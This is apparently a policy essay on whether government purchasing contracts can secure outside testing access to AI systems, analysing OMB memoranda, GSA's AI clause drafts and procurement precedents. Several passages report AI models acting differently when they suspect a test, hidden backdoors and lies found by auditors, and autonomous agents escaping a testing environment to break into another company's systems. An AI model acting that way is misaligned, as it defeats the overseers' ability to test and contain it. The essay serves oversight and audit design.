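# Whether Government Purchasing and Contracts Can Replace Regulation in Securing Access to AI Systems for Testing

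## What testing access is, and the argument that buyers can secure it

Testing access is the permission and practical means for someone other than an AI system's developer to examine how the system behaves or works. Private companies build most of the leading systems, often keep the underlying models on their own computers, and decide who may examine them and how closely. A government that wants access can ask the developer, pass a law that requires it, or make it a condition of buying the product. A purchase condition needs no new law, and some people who study public purchasing think it could achieve much of what a law would.

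An ordinary purchase shows why access is hard to get. Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions, and its staff want to test it before paying. The vendor offers a demonstration and a document instead. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities about purchases like this one. One described a committee that scored the written bids and then picked three candidates for a live demonstration. Cities had to negotiate and sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall. Another employee's team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might make things up, and never discussed accuracy with the vendor.

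The documentation that vendors provide also tends to be thin. Many American local governments now ask vendors for an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions drawn up by the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed forms. Twenty-one reported no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a performance measure without giving a figure. One vendor wrote "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" and did not describe the test data. None of the vendors used a public dataset, so a buyer could not have repeated their tests. Vendors told the researchers that they saw the form partly as advertising, though both vendors and buyers also found it useful for opening a conversation. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), which advises governments on purchasing, tells buyers to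 ask to see the product working in an agency like their own, "not a demo". This is sound advice, but it lets buyers observe the product without testing it.

### What access consists of

Access arrangements vary in depth, in timing, in who does the testing, and in whether anyone else may read the results.

The usual terms for depth of access come from Casper, Ezell and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access lets the tester examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the signals inside the model as it works out an answer), and train it further. The paper separately defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers records such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results. "Deeper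 access" here means everything beyond black-box access.

Documents are the easiest form of access to provide. They can help a tester trace a fault back to the training data or aim tests at known weak spots, but they cannot show that the system behaves as described. That requires at least black-box access, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats as the minimum for an informative audit because the answers come from the actual system. But testers can try only a small fraction of possible inputs, and the result depends on which questions they think to ask. Casper and colleagues point out that this kind of testing can miss rare failures, including backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat its safeguards). The tester also cannot tell whether a response reflects the model or the filters around it. A developer who knows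 the questions in advance can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

Testing for some risks requires a version of the model without safeguards. When a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, an outsider cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which were never trained to refuse. Testers can use them to estimate the most a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The paper classes this as black-box access because the tester still sees only inputs and outputs. But ordinary customers never receive such a version, and the developer has to agree to it separately, so in a negotiation it belongs with deeper access. Fine-tuning, in which the tester trains the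 model further on chosen data, can bring out abilities that prompting alone does not reveal.

Access to a model's internals matters most where the model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's model o3 in which researchers removed the passages of reasoning where the model suspected a test, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which cannot be done through a chat window. Apollo Research tests models for developers before release, so it has an interest in wider access, but the effect is large and bears directly on how far to trust a black-box test that finds no misbehaviour.

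The general benefit of deeper access is less settled. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model they could see. For measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, seeing inside the model barely helped, while more queries helped a good deal. But when the task was to catch a developer who passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, an auditor who saw only the model's final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it made. For spotting lies by language models, an auditor with 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer scored slightly higher than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal view (0.92 against 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Even with full access, though, the average score fell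 from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) complicates the case for deep access. The researchers planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and set an AI investigator to find them. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with plain chat and 58.0% with the best black-box tool. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than that black-box tool. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings, which the target then had to continue as raw text outside the chat format. Customers of a finished chatbot don't normally have that much control, and the tool's advantage shrank sharply on the models that were hardest to audit. Still, a skilled tester with generous black-box access may learn more than an unskilled one with the weights. The depth of access worth demanding also depends on what is being tested. Checking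 a benefits chatbot for bias requires far less than searching for deception in a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

Developers have reasons to resist giving outside testers access to their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists model theft, tampering and leaked credentials among the dangers. The report, written for a British defence think tank with Google's support, concludes that each step towards deeper access makes testing both more rigorous and riskier.

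What a test can change depends on when it happens. Testing before a developer offers a model to customers or the public can change the release itself, and testing before a government awards a contract can change the purchase. Once the system is in service, a bad result can lead only to repair, restriction or withdrawal. Early access also tends to be short. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, had one week, whereas the European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems. Later testing matters too, because updates can change a system after it has been tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an update can make an earlier result misleading within days or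 weeks.

The tester may be the buyer, a government institute or an independent researcher. Most buyers lack the staff and test environments to assess an advanced model themselves. In the United States, specialists at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, test frontier models. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support evaluations for the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for federal agencies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, argues that state testers can also draw on knowledge of national security threats. Independent researchers can test only the systems they can reach. Route Fifty (2026), a news site on state and local government, tried city chatbots already in service and reached three, in Denver, Winter Haven and Atlanta.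 Palo Alto's was offline, and those in Phoenix and Detroit required an app or a phone call.

Developers can often influence what testers publish. Brundage and colleagues describe access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees and which give developers considerable say over the timing, scope and release of findings. Government testers also withhold some findings. The British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it aimed to publish only a selection of its results. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which nearly every limit applied at once. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI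 could redact any non-public information from their report.

### Three routes to access

A purchasing condition is a requirement that a vendor must meet to win or keep government business. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, distinguishes two forms. A floor bars a vendor that refuses the test from winning the contract, while a discriminator only improves the score of a bidder that accepts it. In both cases, a developer that declines risks losing sales but nothing else, unless the government uses other powers.

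An access agreement is a voluntary, negotiated arrangement in which a developer lets a government body test its models without any sale, as several leading developers have done with CAISI. A direct mandate is a law that requires developers to give access whether or not they sell to the government. The EU AI Act is the best-known example. These routes can be combined. For example, a legislature can require public agencies to put access terms in their contracts, which leaves the agencies no choice but still allows vendors not to bid.

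### The argument for substitution

Few people defend the strongest version of the argument, that purchasing makes a mandate unnecessary. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, a 2021 essay by Leila Doty and Lauren Sarkesian in Issues in Science and Technology, argued early on that federal buying could push the largest technology firms towards better practice, but as one part of a wider regulatory strategy. The Federation of American Scientists calls procurement the "first line of defense" and notes that AI legislation can be difficult, especially in the states. Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, comes closest to the strongest version, arguing that federal purchasing can impose the equivalent of mandatory licensing even though a 2026 executive order on frontier models disclaims it. This is a prediction and partly a warning, since the public may see little of the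 process. Combined and taken to its strongest form, the argument has five premises.

1. Purchasing conditions can impose testing. Agencies already write requirements into tenders and contracts, so they can require a vendor to submit its system to a test.
2. Contract terms can secure the depth that the test needs. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that cities demand documentation, logs and, "where feasible", access to model interfaces for independent review. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement* favours a menu of standard clauses. Much hangs on "where feasible", because the vendor may be an integrator, a company that builds another firm's model into its own product and has no deeper access to pass on. The contract then needs a flow-down, a duty that the contractor must impose on its own suppliers.
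3. Buyers have enough leverage. Tillipman observes that the US government is at once the largest buyer, the author of the rules and the gatekeeper to federal business. A city that wants one chatbot is in a weaker position, and Johnson and colleagues count lack of leverage among the problems that city employees described.
4. Refusals can be overcome. Doty and Sarkesian recount that US Customs and Border Protection could not explain the failures of a biometric system it had bought, because the vendor held that the technology was proprietary. The premise requires that a government facing such an answer can change it, or can do without the vendor.
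5. What governments buy covers what needs testing, and buyers will use their rights for the public. The first half is about products and the second about motives. Brundage and colleagues want audits to reach systems that a developer uses only inside the company, which no agency buys. And an agency with a right to test may care mainly about whether the product works for its own staff.

If all five hold, governments can get the access they need as customers, without a mandate. If any of them fails, so does that conclusion, though purchasing may still secure something useful.

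### Four tests for a substitute

Any route that stands in for a mandate has to supply four things.

Depth is whether the tester gets enough access to answer the question at hand. Hurel and colleagues found no accepted framework for matching kinds of evaluation to kinds of access.

Reach is the range of developers, models and moments that the route covers, including models not yet released and developers that never sell to a government.

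*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) likens purchasing standards to the notification that US medical device makers file with the Food and Drug Administration before marketing many of their products. The comparison is weak when a developer refuses to comply, because a device maker has a legal duty to file, while a software vendor that dislikes a purchasing standard can sell to someone else.

Access is durable if it survives a change of government, a new contract or a quarrel with the vendor. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) claims that testing demands in procurement survive political cycles better than separate AI statutes, and Tillipman also expects federal risk frameworks to outlast the administrations that create them. In one clear counterexample, the Trump administration revoked a 2024 Biden administration memorandum that required federal agencies to test certain AI systems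 in real-world conditions and have them independently evaluated.

Purchasing would be a full substitute if it matched a mandate on all four tests, so that going without the law would not reduce access. It would be a partial substitute if it matched a mandate only for some systems or some depths of access, leaving a law to cover the rest. It would be a stopgap if it supplied some access while no law exists, which it could do without being durable. In each case, the fair comparison is with a mandate as legislators would actually write it and officials would enforce it, since a statute can also require only shallow access or exempt the wrong developers.

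## How a purchasing condition becomes a testing requirement

The first premise of the argument, that agencies can make a test a condition of purchase, is the easiest of the five to defend. Governments routinely attach conditions to contracts, and some of those conditions have changed how whole industries build and document their products. Tillipman gives the fullest account of how this could happen with AI in the United States. She describes three pathways, ranging from an act of Congress, which has the most formal authority and is the easiest for outsiders to see, to a condition that one official writes into one contract.

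### Three pathways

Congress can set by law what agencies may buy. A new administration cannot cancel such a law with a memorandum, so it should last longer than the alternatives. But Congress still has to pass it, which makes this route little use to anyone who turned to purchasing because AI legislation had stalled.

The executive branch can also act without Congress. The president signs an order, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the office that sets management policy for federal agencies, turns into a memorandum. Agencies then turn the memorandum into contract clauses. They don't have to wait for changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, because they can issue a "deviation", an authorised departure from it for a whole class of contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General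 Services Administration (GSA) used a deviation for its own AI clause.

This pathway can take less than ten months. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, under which the language models that agencies buy should be truthful and politically neutral. In December the Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), usually known as M-26-04. On May 8, 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) attached a ready-made clause for the department's purchasing staff to insert in contracts.

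In Tillipman's third pathway, a contracting officer, the official with authority to sign for the agency, writes the condition into a single solicitation, without a statute, regulation or government-wide clause. The officer can also consider a company's record on testing when deciding whether it is "responsible", meaning fit to perform the contract.

The law limits the buyer most in which tests it can require. Federal agencies may restrict competition only as far as their needs require, and a company can protest a condition that goes further. An agency could easily defend testing whether a benefits chatbot gives correct answers. It would have more trouble justifying a requirement to test whether a tool that summarises invoices can help with biological weapons, even if the public would like someone to run that test on the underlying model.

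### Floors and discriminators

Tillipman thinks a discriminator often has more effect at first than a pass-or-fail floor, though the floor looks stronger. Suppose an agency wants a coding assistant and announces that it will give credit to bidders whose models CAISI has tested. A company that skips the test can still win, but it does not know how close the competition will be, and the test may cost little compared with the value of the contract. It is safer to get tested before bidding, and rivals will reason the same way. Once most of them have been tested, the agency can turn the credit into a pass-or-fail condition without losing many bidders. By then, companies will have changed their behaviour without any requirement for opponents of regulation to fight.

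Buyers' caution adds to the pressure. No official wants to have chosen the model behind a major cyber incident, and a completed government evaluation helps the official defend the choice, even if the solicitation never mentioned one. Tillipman expects this to happen with the voluntary testing framework in the June 2026 executive order.

That seems plausible, at least for companies that want federal business. But a discriminator of this kind rewards simply taking part. Unless the solicitation specifies what the testers must be able to see, a developer that allowed a week of chat access could earn the same credit as one that supplied a version of its model without safeguards.

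### Reaching a developer that signed nothing

When an agency buys AI through a reseller, a cloud company or an integrator, a flow-down clause can still apply to the model developer if it requires each subcontractor to pass the duty on to the next. The Department of Energy clause works this way and applies to subcontractors "at all tiers".

When a contractor copies the clause into a subcontract, it must replace "the Contracting Officer" with "Contractor Representatives". The main contractor must give the government's contracting officer, on request, a summary of its yearly check that the system still complies. A developer working under a subcontract must give that summary to its own customer instead, so the agency depends on the contractor to ask for it and pass it on.

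Contractors also have a reason to make demands of developers even when no clause requires it. A company that falsely certifies compliance with a contract can be liable under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, if it knew the certification was false or recklessly or deliberately avoided finding out. Damages are three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim, and a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. An integrator therefore takes a risk when it vouches for a model it has never examined. Tillipman expects integrators to protect themselves by writing duties such as incident reporting and cooperation with audits into their agreements with developers.

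The false statement must also be "material", which roughly means that it could influence the government's decision to pay. M-26-04 tells agencies to label its main requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The label would also help in a False Claims Act case, though the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant to materiality but does not prove it.

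All this gives companies good reason to tell the truth about testing but much less reason to allow it. If a developer openly refuses a test and the integrator reports the refusal accurately, neither has made a false claim. OMB concedes in M-26-04 that when an agency buys through a third party, what it can learn about the model depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.

### What three earlier conditions produced

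Tillipman supports her prediction with three older purchasing conditions. All three changed what vendors did, but they differ a good deal in whether anyone outside the vendor did any testing.

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Congress passed it in 1986 without any means of enforcement and strengthened it in 1998, and enforceable standards took effect in 2001. Vendors that wanted federal business had to document how far their products conformed, and other large buyers began asking for the same document. Many vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into a single product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. This is the best example of government purchasing changing products sold to other buyers, but it is a weak precedent for testing because a vendor can sell to the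 government without any outsider having tested its claims. The vendor usually just fills in a standard form about its own product. Some agencies do check products themselves, and the Department of Homeland Security trains people in a common method for doing so.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is a much better precedent. OMB set it up by memorandum in December 2011 to give agencies a common way to approve cloud services, and it began operating the following year. It soon became a practical condition of selling cloud services to the government, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. To win approval, a cloud provider normally has an accredited outside firm examine its security controls, scan its systems for weaknesses and try to break in. The provider usually chooses and pays that firm, which is an obvious conflict of interest. Still, companies that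 guard their systems closely have let outsiders attack them to win federal customers, and they did so for a decade before the programme had a statute behind it.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers defence contractors, took far longer. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon later required contractors that held such information to meet a federal security standard by the end of 2017, but mostly relied on them to report their own compliance. In 2019 it announced CMMC, which would use outside assessors to check compliance. Industry pushback narrowed the scheme and, by Tillipman's account, slowed it for years. A 2021 revision let many contractors assess themselves. The CMMC clause began to enter contracts only in November 2025, fifteen years after the original order. Self-assessment came first, with wider use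 of outside certification scheduled for a year later.

A purchasing condition can produce testing by outsiders, and FedRAMP shows that it can do so fairly quickly. FedRAMP and CMMC both have a published set of security controls and accredited assessors to check them. Section 508 also has published standards, but it doesn't require an outside assessment as a condition of sale. For frontier AI, the controls and the pool of assessors are both still immature, and testers have no agreed list of controls that would show a model to be safe. CMMC also shows that while the government works out how to check compliance, contractors certify themselves and have a strong incentive to lobby to keep doing so.

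### What federal rules for buying AI require

The federal government already requires testing of the AI it buys. The requirement comes from *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-22, which replaced a Biden administration memorandum on the same subject. Congress supplied some of the authority through the Advancing American AI Act, which told OMB to find a way to align AI contracts with federal AI policy. The memorandum covers solicitations issued from the end of September 2025 and older contracts that agencies renew or extend after that date.

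While researching the market, agencies should seek demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use. When comparing proposals, they must test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" and should consider building a test environment on their own networks. After the award, the contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year.

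After awarding a contract, the agency must evaluate the product with test data it has defined itself. The vendor should not be able to see the data used in independent evaluations, which makes it harder to tune the product to the test. Vendors must also provide "the access and time necessary" to complete the evaluation. OMB encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before they go into service, and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. A federal buyer who follows these rules is much better placed to test a product than the city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed.

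Two features of the text weaken it as a source of testing access. First, an agency may let the vendor do the testing, provided the agency watches closely and obtains results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce them, "if practicable". An agency with no AI testers of its own will find this option attractive. Second, OMB does not define how deep the access must go. The stated purpose of the evaluation is to check that the system is fit for its intended use, and black-box access will often be enough for that. The memorandum does not mention access to versions without safeguards or to the model's internal activity. An agency could argue that its evaluation made deeper access "necessary", but it would have to persuade the vendor.

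The memorandum also has large exclusions. It does not apply to the intelligence agencies, AI that is part of a national security system, or common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

M-26-04, which OMB issued eight months later, is mostly about documents. Whenever an agency seeks to buy a large language model, it must request four things:

- the acceptable use policy
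- a summary, or "card", describing the model, the system or the data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the rules on truthfulness and neutrality

For some uses, the agency may decide it needs more and ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations and the methods behind them, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, and information about the vendor's red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). This information would help the agency design a test, but M-26-04 gives it no right to run one. The memorandum also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. It expires in December 2027 unless the director of OMB decides otherwise.

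The policy lost more of its testing requirements when the Department of Energy turned it into contract language. In its letter to purchasing staff, the department says that systems must undergo validation testing for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and robustness before deployment, and that vendors must support independent testing. One method it names is prompt-pair analysis, in which a tester asks matching questions about, say, two political parties and compares the answers. Under the clause that vendors sign, the contractor runs the bias tests, while the government can define or approve the questions and receive summary results on request. The contractor must also supply features that let the government log interactions and monitor the model's performance, so the agency does not rely entirely on the contractor's account. But the clause never plainly says that the government, or anyone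 it appoints, may test the system before accepting it.

The enforcement terms are stronger. If a contractor fails to correct a violation by the deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. However, the clause does not yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run nearly all of the department's national laboratories.

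These texts support the first premise. Federal agencies can require testing as a condition of purchase, and on paper they already do. The texts also show that a duty to test tends to become a duty to report as it moves from policy into contracts, because reports are easier for vendors to supply and for agencies to handle.

### California's purchasing order

California shows how far a state's claims about purchasing can exceed its requirements. *Executive Order N-5-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on March 30, 2026, opens by describing public procurement as "one of the most powerful tools available to governments" for shaping markets. Some commentators took this at face value. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argued that AI vendors would have to meet California's standard or give up a market they could not afford to lose, with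 "no legislation needed".

The order itself is much more cautious. Newsom gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications that the state "may" add to its contracting process, where existing purchasing law allows. Companies would use these to "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. He also asked for recommendations on how the state can avoid contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. The order does not require a company to let anyone test its system. The better reading comes from the law firm Ropes & Gray, which called the order "legally modest in its ambition" in *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026).

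An attestation can still matter, since a company may hesitate to sign something it knows is false. But California was asking for the kind of evidence that Kuehnert and colleagues found thin in vendors' AI FactSheets. Less than eight months later, the administration announced recommendations that would require AI companies to undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, whether or not they sell to the state (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

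### A powerful channel that the public can barely see

Tillipman thinks purchasing conditions work on suppliers, but she does not recommend governing by them. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), published three months before her June account of the three pathways, called "regulation by contract" flexible but profoundly inadequate. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them. The government and a vendor can amend them without public debate, and if the government breaks a term, the vendor's remedy is usually money, paid months or years later. The June account keeps this criticism and adds that contracts are very effective at pressuring companies to comply. That is consistent with the criticism, which concerns what contracts can do to the government rather than to vendors.

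Her criticism matters for testing partly because some of the most consequential AI purchases take place outside the ordinary rules. The Pentagon often uses "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation and contain only the safeguards the parties negotiate. An agency that buys this way has no standard set of clauses to start from, so it gets a right to test only if it asks for one and the company agrees. In a separate paper on the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies, Tillipman (2026) concludes that the more serious failure is the government's inability to secure adequate transparency and audit rights when it buys AI through commercial channels.

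The other difficulty is that outsiders may not know what a test consisted of. FedRAMP developed around a public list of security requirements, but the framework in the June 2026 order relies on a classified benchmark. If agencies start to reward participation, a company could lose business because of a standard it cannot examine or challenge. Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay secret, since developers would otherwise train their models to pass. She wants the government to publish the general method, accredit outside assessors and keep only the threat details classified.

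Even the ordinary rules help people outside government very little. OMB's M-25-22 prohibits contracts from stopping an agency from sharing a vendor's test methods and results internally, but it includes no such protection for sharing them with the public.

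## What testing rights contract texts grant

A policy that tells agencies to test AI gives them no access until a contract obliges the vendor to provide it, so whether purchasing can secure sufficiently deep tests depends on contract wording. The best American text to examine is clause 552.239-7001, which GSA wrote for its own contracts. GSA released a draft on March 6, 2026, published a heavily revised one on June 17 after strong objections from industry, and issued a final version at the end of September. The two drafts show how much access the government first asked for and how much remained after the objections.

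### What a tester could do under the March draft

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government the right to run automated assessments of an AI system "at any time using its own benchmarks". The contractor had to supply tools for running these benchmarks (sets of test questions) on the production system, the one government staff use. The government could test for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chose, and it did not have to reveal its questions or methods.

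Suppose an agency buys a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefits. Under this draft, a tester could send it ten thousand questions overnight without warning, compare its answers to different kinds of applicants, and repeat the test after every update. This is far more access than city buyers got from the demonstrations they described to Johnson and colleagues. It also suits bias testing, since Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries helped a good deal in measuring bias. The draft classed the test questions as government data and barred contractors from training their models on such data, so a vendor would breach the contract if it trained the chatbot on questions it found in its logs.

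All of this was black-box access, and only to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so the tester would see answers after they had passed through the vendor's filters. The draft included no right to fine-tune the model, examine its internal activity or obtain a version without safeguards. These limits hardly matter for testing the benefits chatbot, but they matter a great deal for testing whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack.

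The licence terms came closest to granting deeper access. They allowed the government to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" and did not allow the system to refuse requests because of the company's discretionary policies. A tester could have argued that searching for dangerous abilities was a lawful purpose and that the vendor therefore had to switch off any filters that enforced its own usage rules. But the draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so any refusals learned in training would have remained. The tester would have had a system less restricted than the ordinary product but more restricted than the helpful-only versions that Charnock and colleagues describe.

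On request, the contractor had to explain how the system made decisions, how the company tested for bias, and what limitations it knew of, but it only had to provide "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". A vendor that had never measured its chatbot's accuracy for different groups would therefore have had no figures to hand over. The system also had to summarise the steps between a question and its answer, including any reasoning or searches. These summaries help trace errors, but they would not have allowed an experiment like Apollo Research's, which required editing the model's reasoning.

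The draft also gave agencies time to test a replacement model before it went into service. The contractor had to make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. Thirty calendar days is roughly what the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The new model might already be on sale to other customers, so this was not pre-release testing in the usual sense. If a test went badly, the agency could suspend use of the system until the contractor fixed the problem.

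The draft gave independent researchers nothing directly. The government would have had to keep the vendor's confidential documents secret unless the law required disclosure, but it would have owned the system's answers to its test questions. The draft did not prohibit agencies from publishing their own results or require them to do so.

### What changed in June

The revised clause keeps almost all of the government's right to test. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts and finds that the government could still run unannounced assessments with its own benchmarks. It would have to reveal its methods only if it took action against a contractor for biased AI. The tester of the housing chatbot could therefore run the same overnight test under either draft.

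The June draft removed the broad licence and limited the government to using the system's commercially available features for the purposes of the contract. It also dropped the rule against refusals based on company policy, which had been the tester's best argument for having the filters switched off.

GSA also narrowed the range of AI systems covered. The March draft applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term it left undefined, while the June draft applied only where a large language model would process government data. The June draft would have given border officials no right to test a face-matching system like the one that Customs and Border Protection could not explain. However, it covered all contracts that GSA administers, whereas the March draft was tied to GSA's main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

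The June draft also exempted language models built into common commercial products and those incidental to the purchase. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), filed for an association of small and medium-sized technology companies, pointed out that ChatGPT might be common enough to escape the clause, while a specialised medical model would have to comply. If contracting officers read the exemption that way, the government would lose its testing right over the models its staff use most.

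The best-known addition to the new draft protects company secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that contractors need not disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. This changed little for code and weights, because the March draft had only required existing commercial documents, and no company includes its weights in those. The protection for trade secrets could matter more. Contractors still had to describe their tests for bias and any biases they knew of, but a company could call the useful details of those tests a trade secret. An agency that disagreed would have to dispute the claim before seeing the details.

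GSA softened some terms between its March and June drafts but tightened others. President Trump's July 2025 executive order set out principles on truthful and politically neutral AI, which M-26-04 tells agencies to write into contracts. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to meet these principles, while the June draft required them to "ensure" compliance. The March draft also let the parties to an individual order renegotiate the licence and the terms for trying out new models, though not the right to test. The June draft removed that option and required the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment.

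### The final clause

When GSA published the June draft, it had not decided whether to put the clause into force through a deviation, formal rulemaking or both (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It chose to begin with a deviation. Will reported on October 1 that the clause could be used immediately, but Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gave October 19 as its effective date. GSA had accepted some of the changes industry groups requested.

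The final GSA clause still includes a right to test. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a post on a personal blog, describes the clause as combining notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. Zava would copy this structure into private contracts, but warns that other customers should not assume they have GSA's bargaining power. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some in industry who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

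Federal buyers now have a standard clause that lets them run their own tests. The clause may not last, because GSA can withdraw a deviation more easily than a rule that has gone through formal rulemaking.

### Vendors' objections to the test

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the neutrality principles. Some trade associations also criticised the testing provisions. The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents makers of business software, wrote that many contractors lack the technical ability to provide the automated testing tools. It noted that the draft set no limits on the scope, frequency or method of the government's tests. It wanted advance notice and widely accepted benchmarks instead of undisclosed ones, and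 pointed out that OMB's M-25-22 lets agencies leave testing to vendors where appropriate.

The complaint about tools is reasonable for a small company whose product has no programming interface. The requests for notice and familiar benchmarks are harder to accept because they would let vendors prepare for the test. Under M-25-22, agencies are to keep their test data secret to prevent this.

ACT makes a better case. It accepts that companies that saw the test questions might build models to pass them, and asks only for a general description of the method when the parties sign the contract. Without that description, a contractor could spend heavily on meeting a reasonable reading of "neutral" and still lose the contract because an official read the word differently. It would then owe the cost of removing the system, up to a cap that the contracting officer sets. Publishing the method but keeping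 the questions secret would meet most of this objection and burden the tester very little.

### Why the chain breaks at the integrator

The most serious objection is that the company that signs the contract often cannot deliver what the clause requires. Suppose the seller of the housing chatbot is an integrator that pays a developer for access to its model, under a standard agreement the developer offers to thousands of customers. The integrator agrees to GSA's clause, which overrides conflicting commercial terms, but the clause cannot impose duties on a developer that never signed it. Pullin and colleagues note that the developer may not know it is supporting a federal contract.

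The March draft made the contractor responsible for the developer's compliance. In *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*, Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) predicted difficult negotiations with commercial vendors, which might be unwilling or unable to change their standard terms. The June draft divided the supply chain into four roles: the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it and the provider that delivers the finished service. Each role had its own flow-down clause. A contractor could show compliance by passing on the relevant duties to the other company or by obtaining a signed statement that the company had carried them out.

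The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that sell commercial products to the government. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), filed on August 3, argue that contractors cannot secure model providers' compliance through either contract terms or signed statements. According to the Coalition, the major providers will not negotiate their standard terms, which leave no room for duties that a customer wants to pass on, and they do not sign separate statements for each customer's contracts. The contractor therefore depends on the cooperation of a company it has no leverage over. The Business Software Alliance calls these duties "flow ups" because the integrator would be trying to impose them on a supplier that doesn't need its business.

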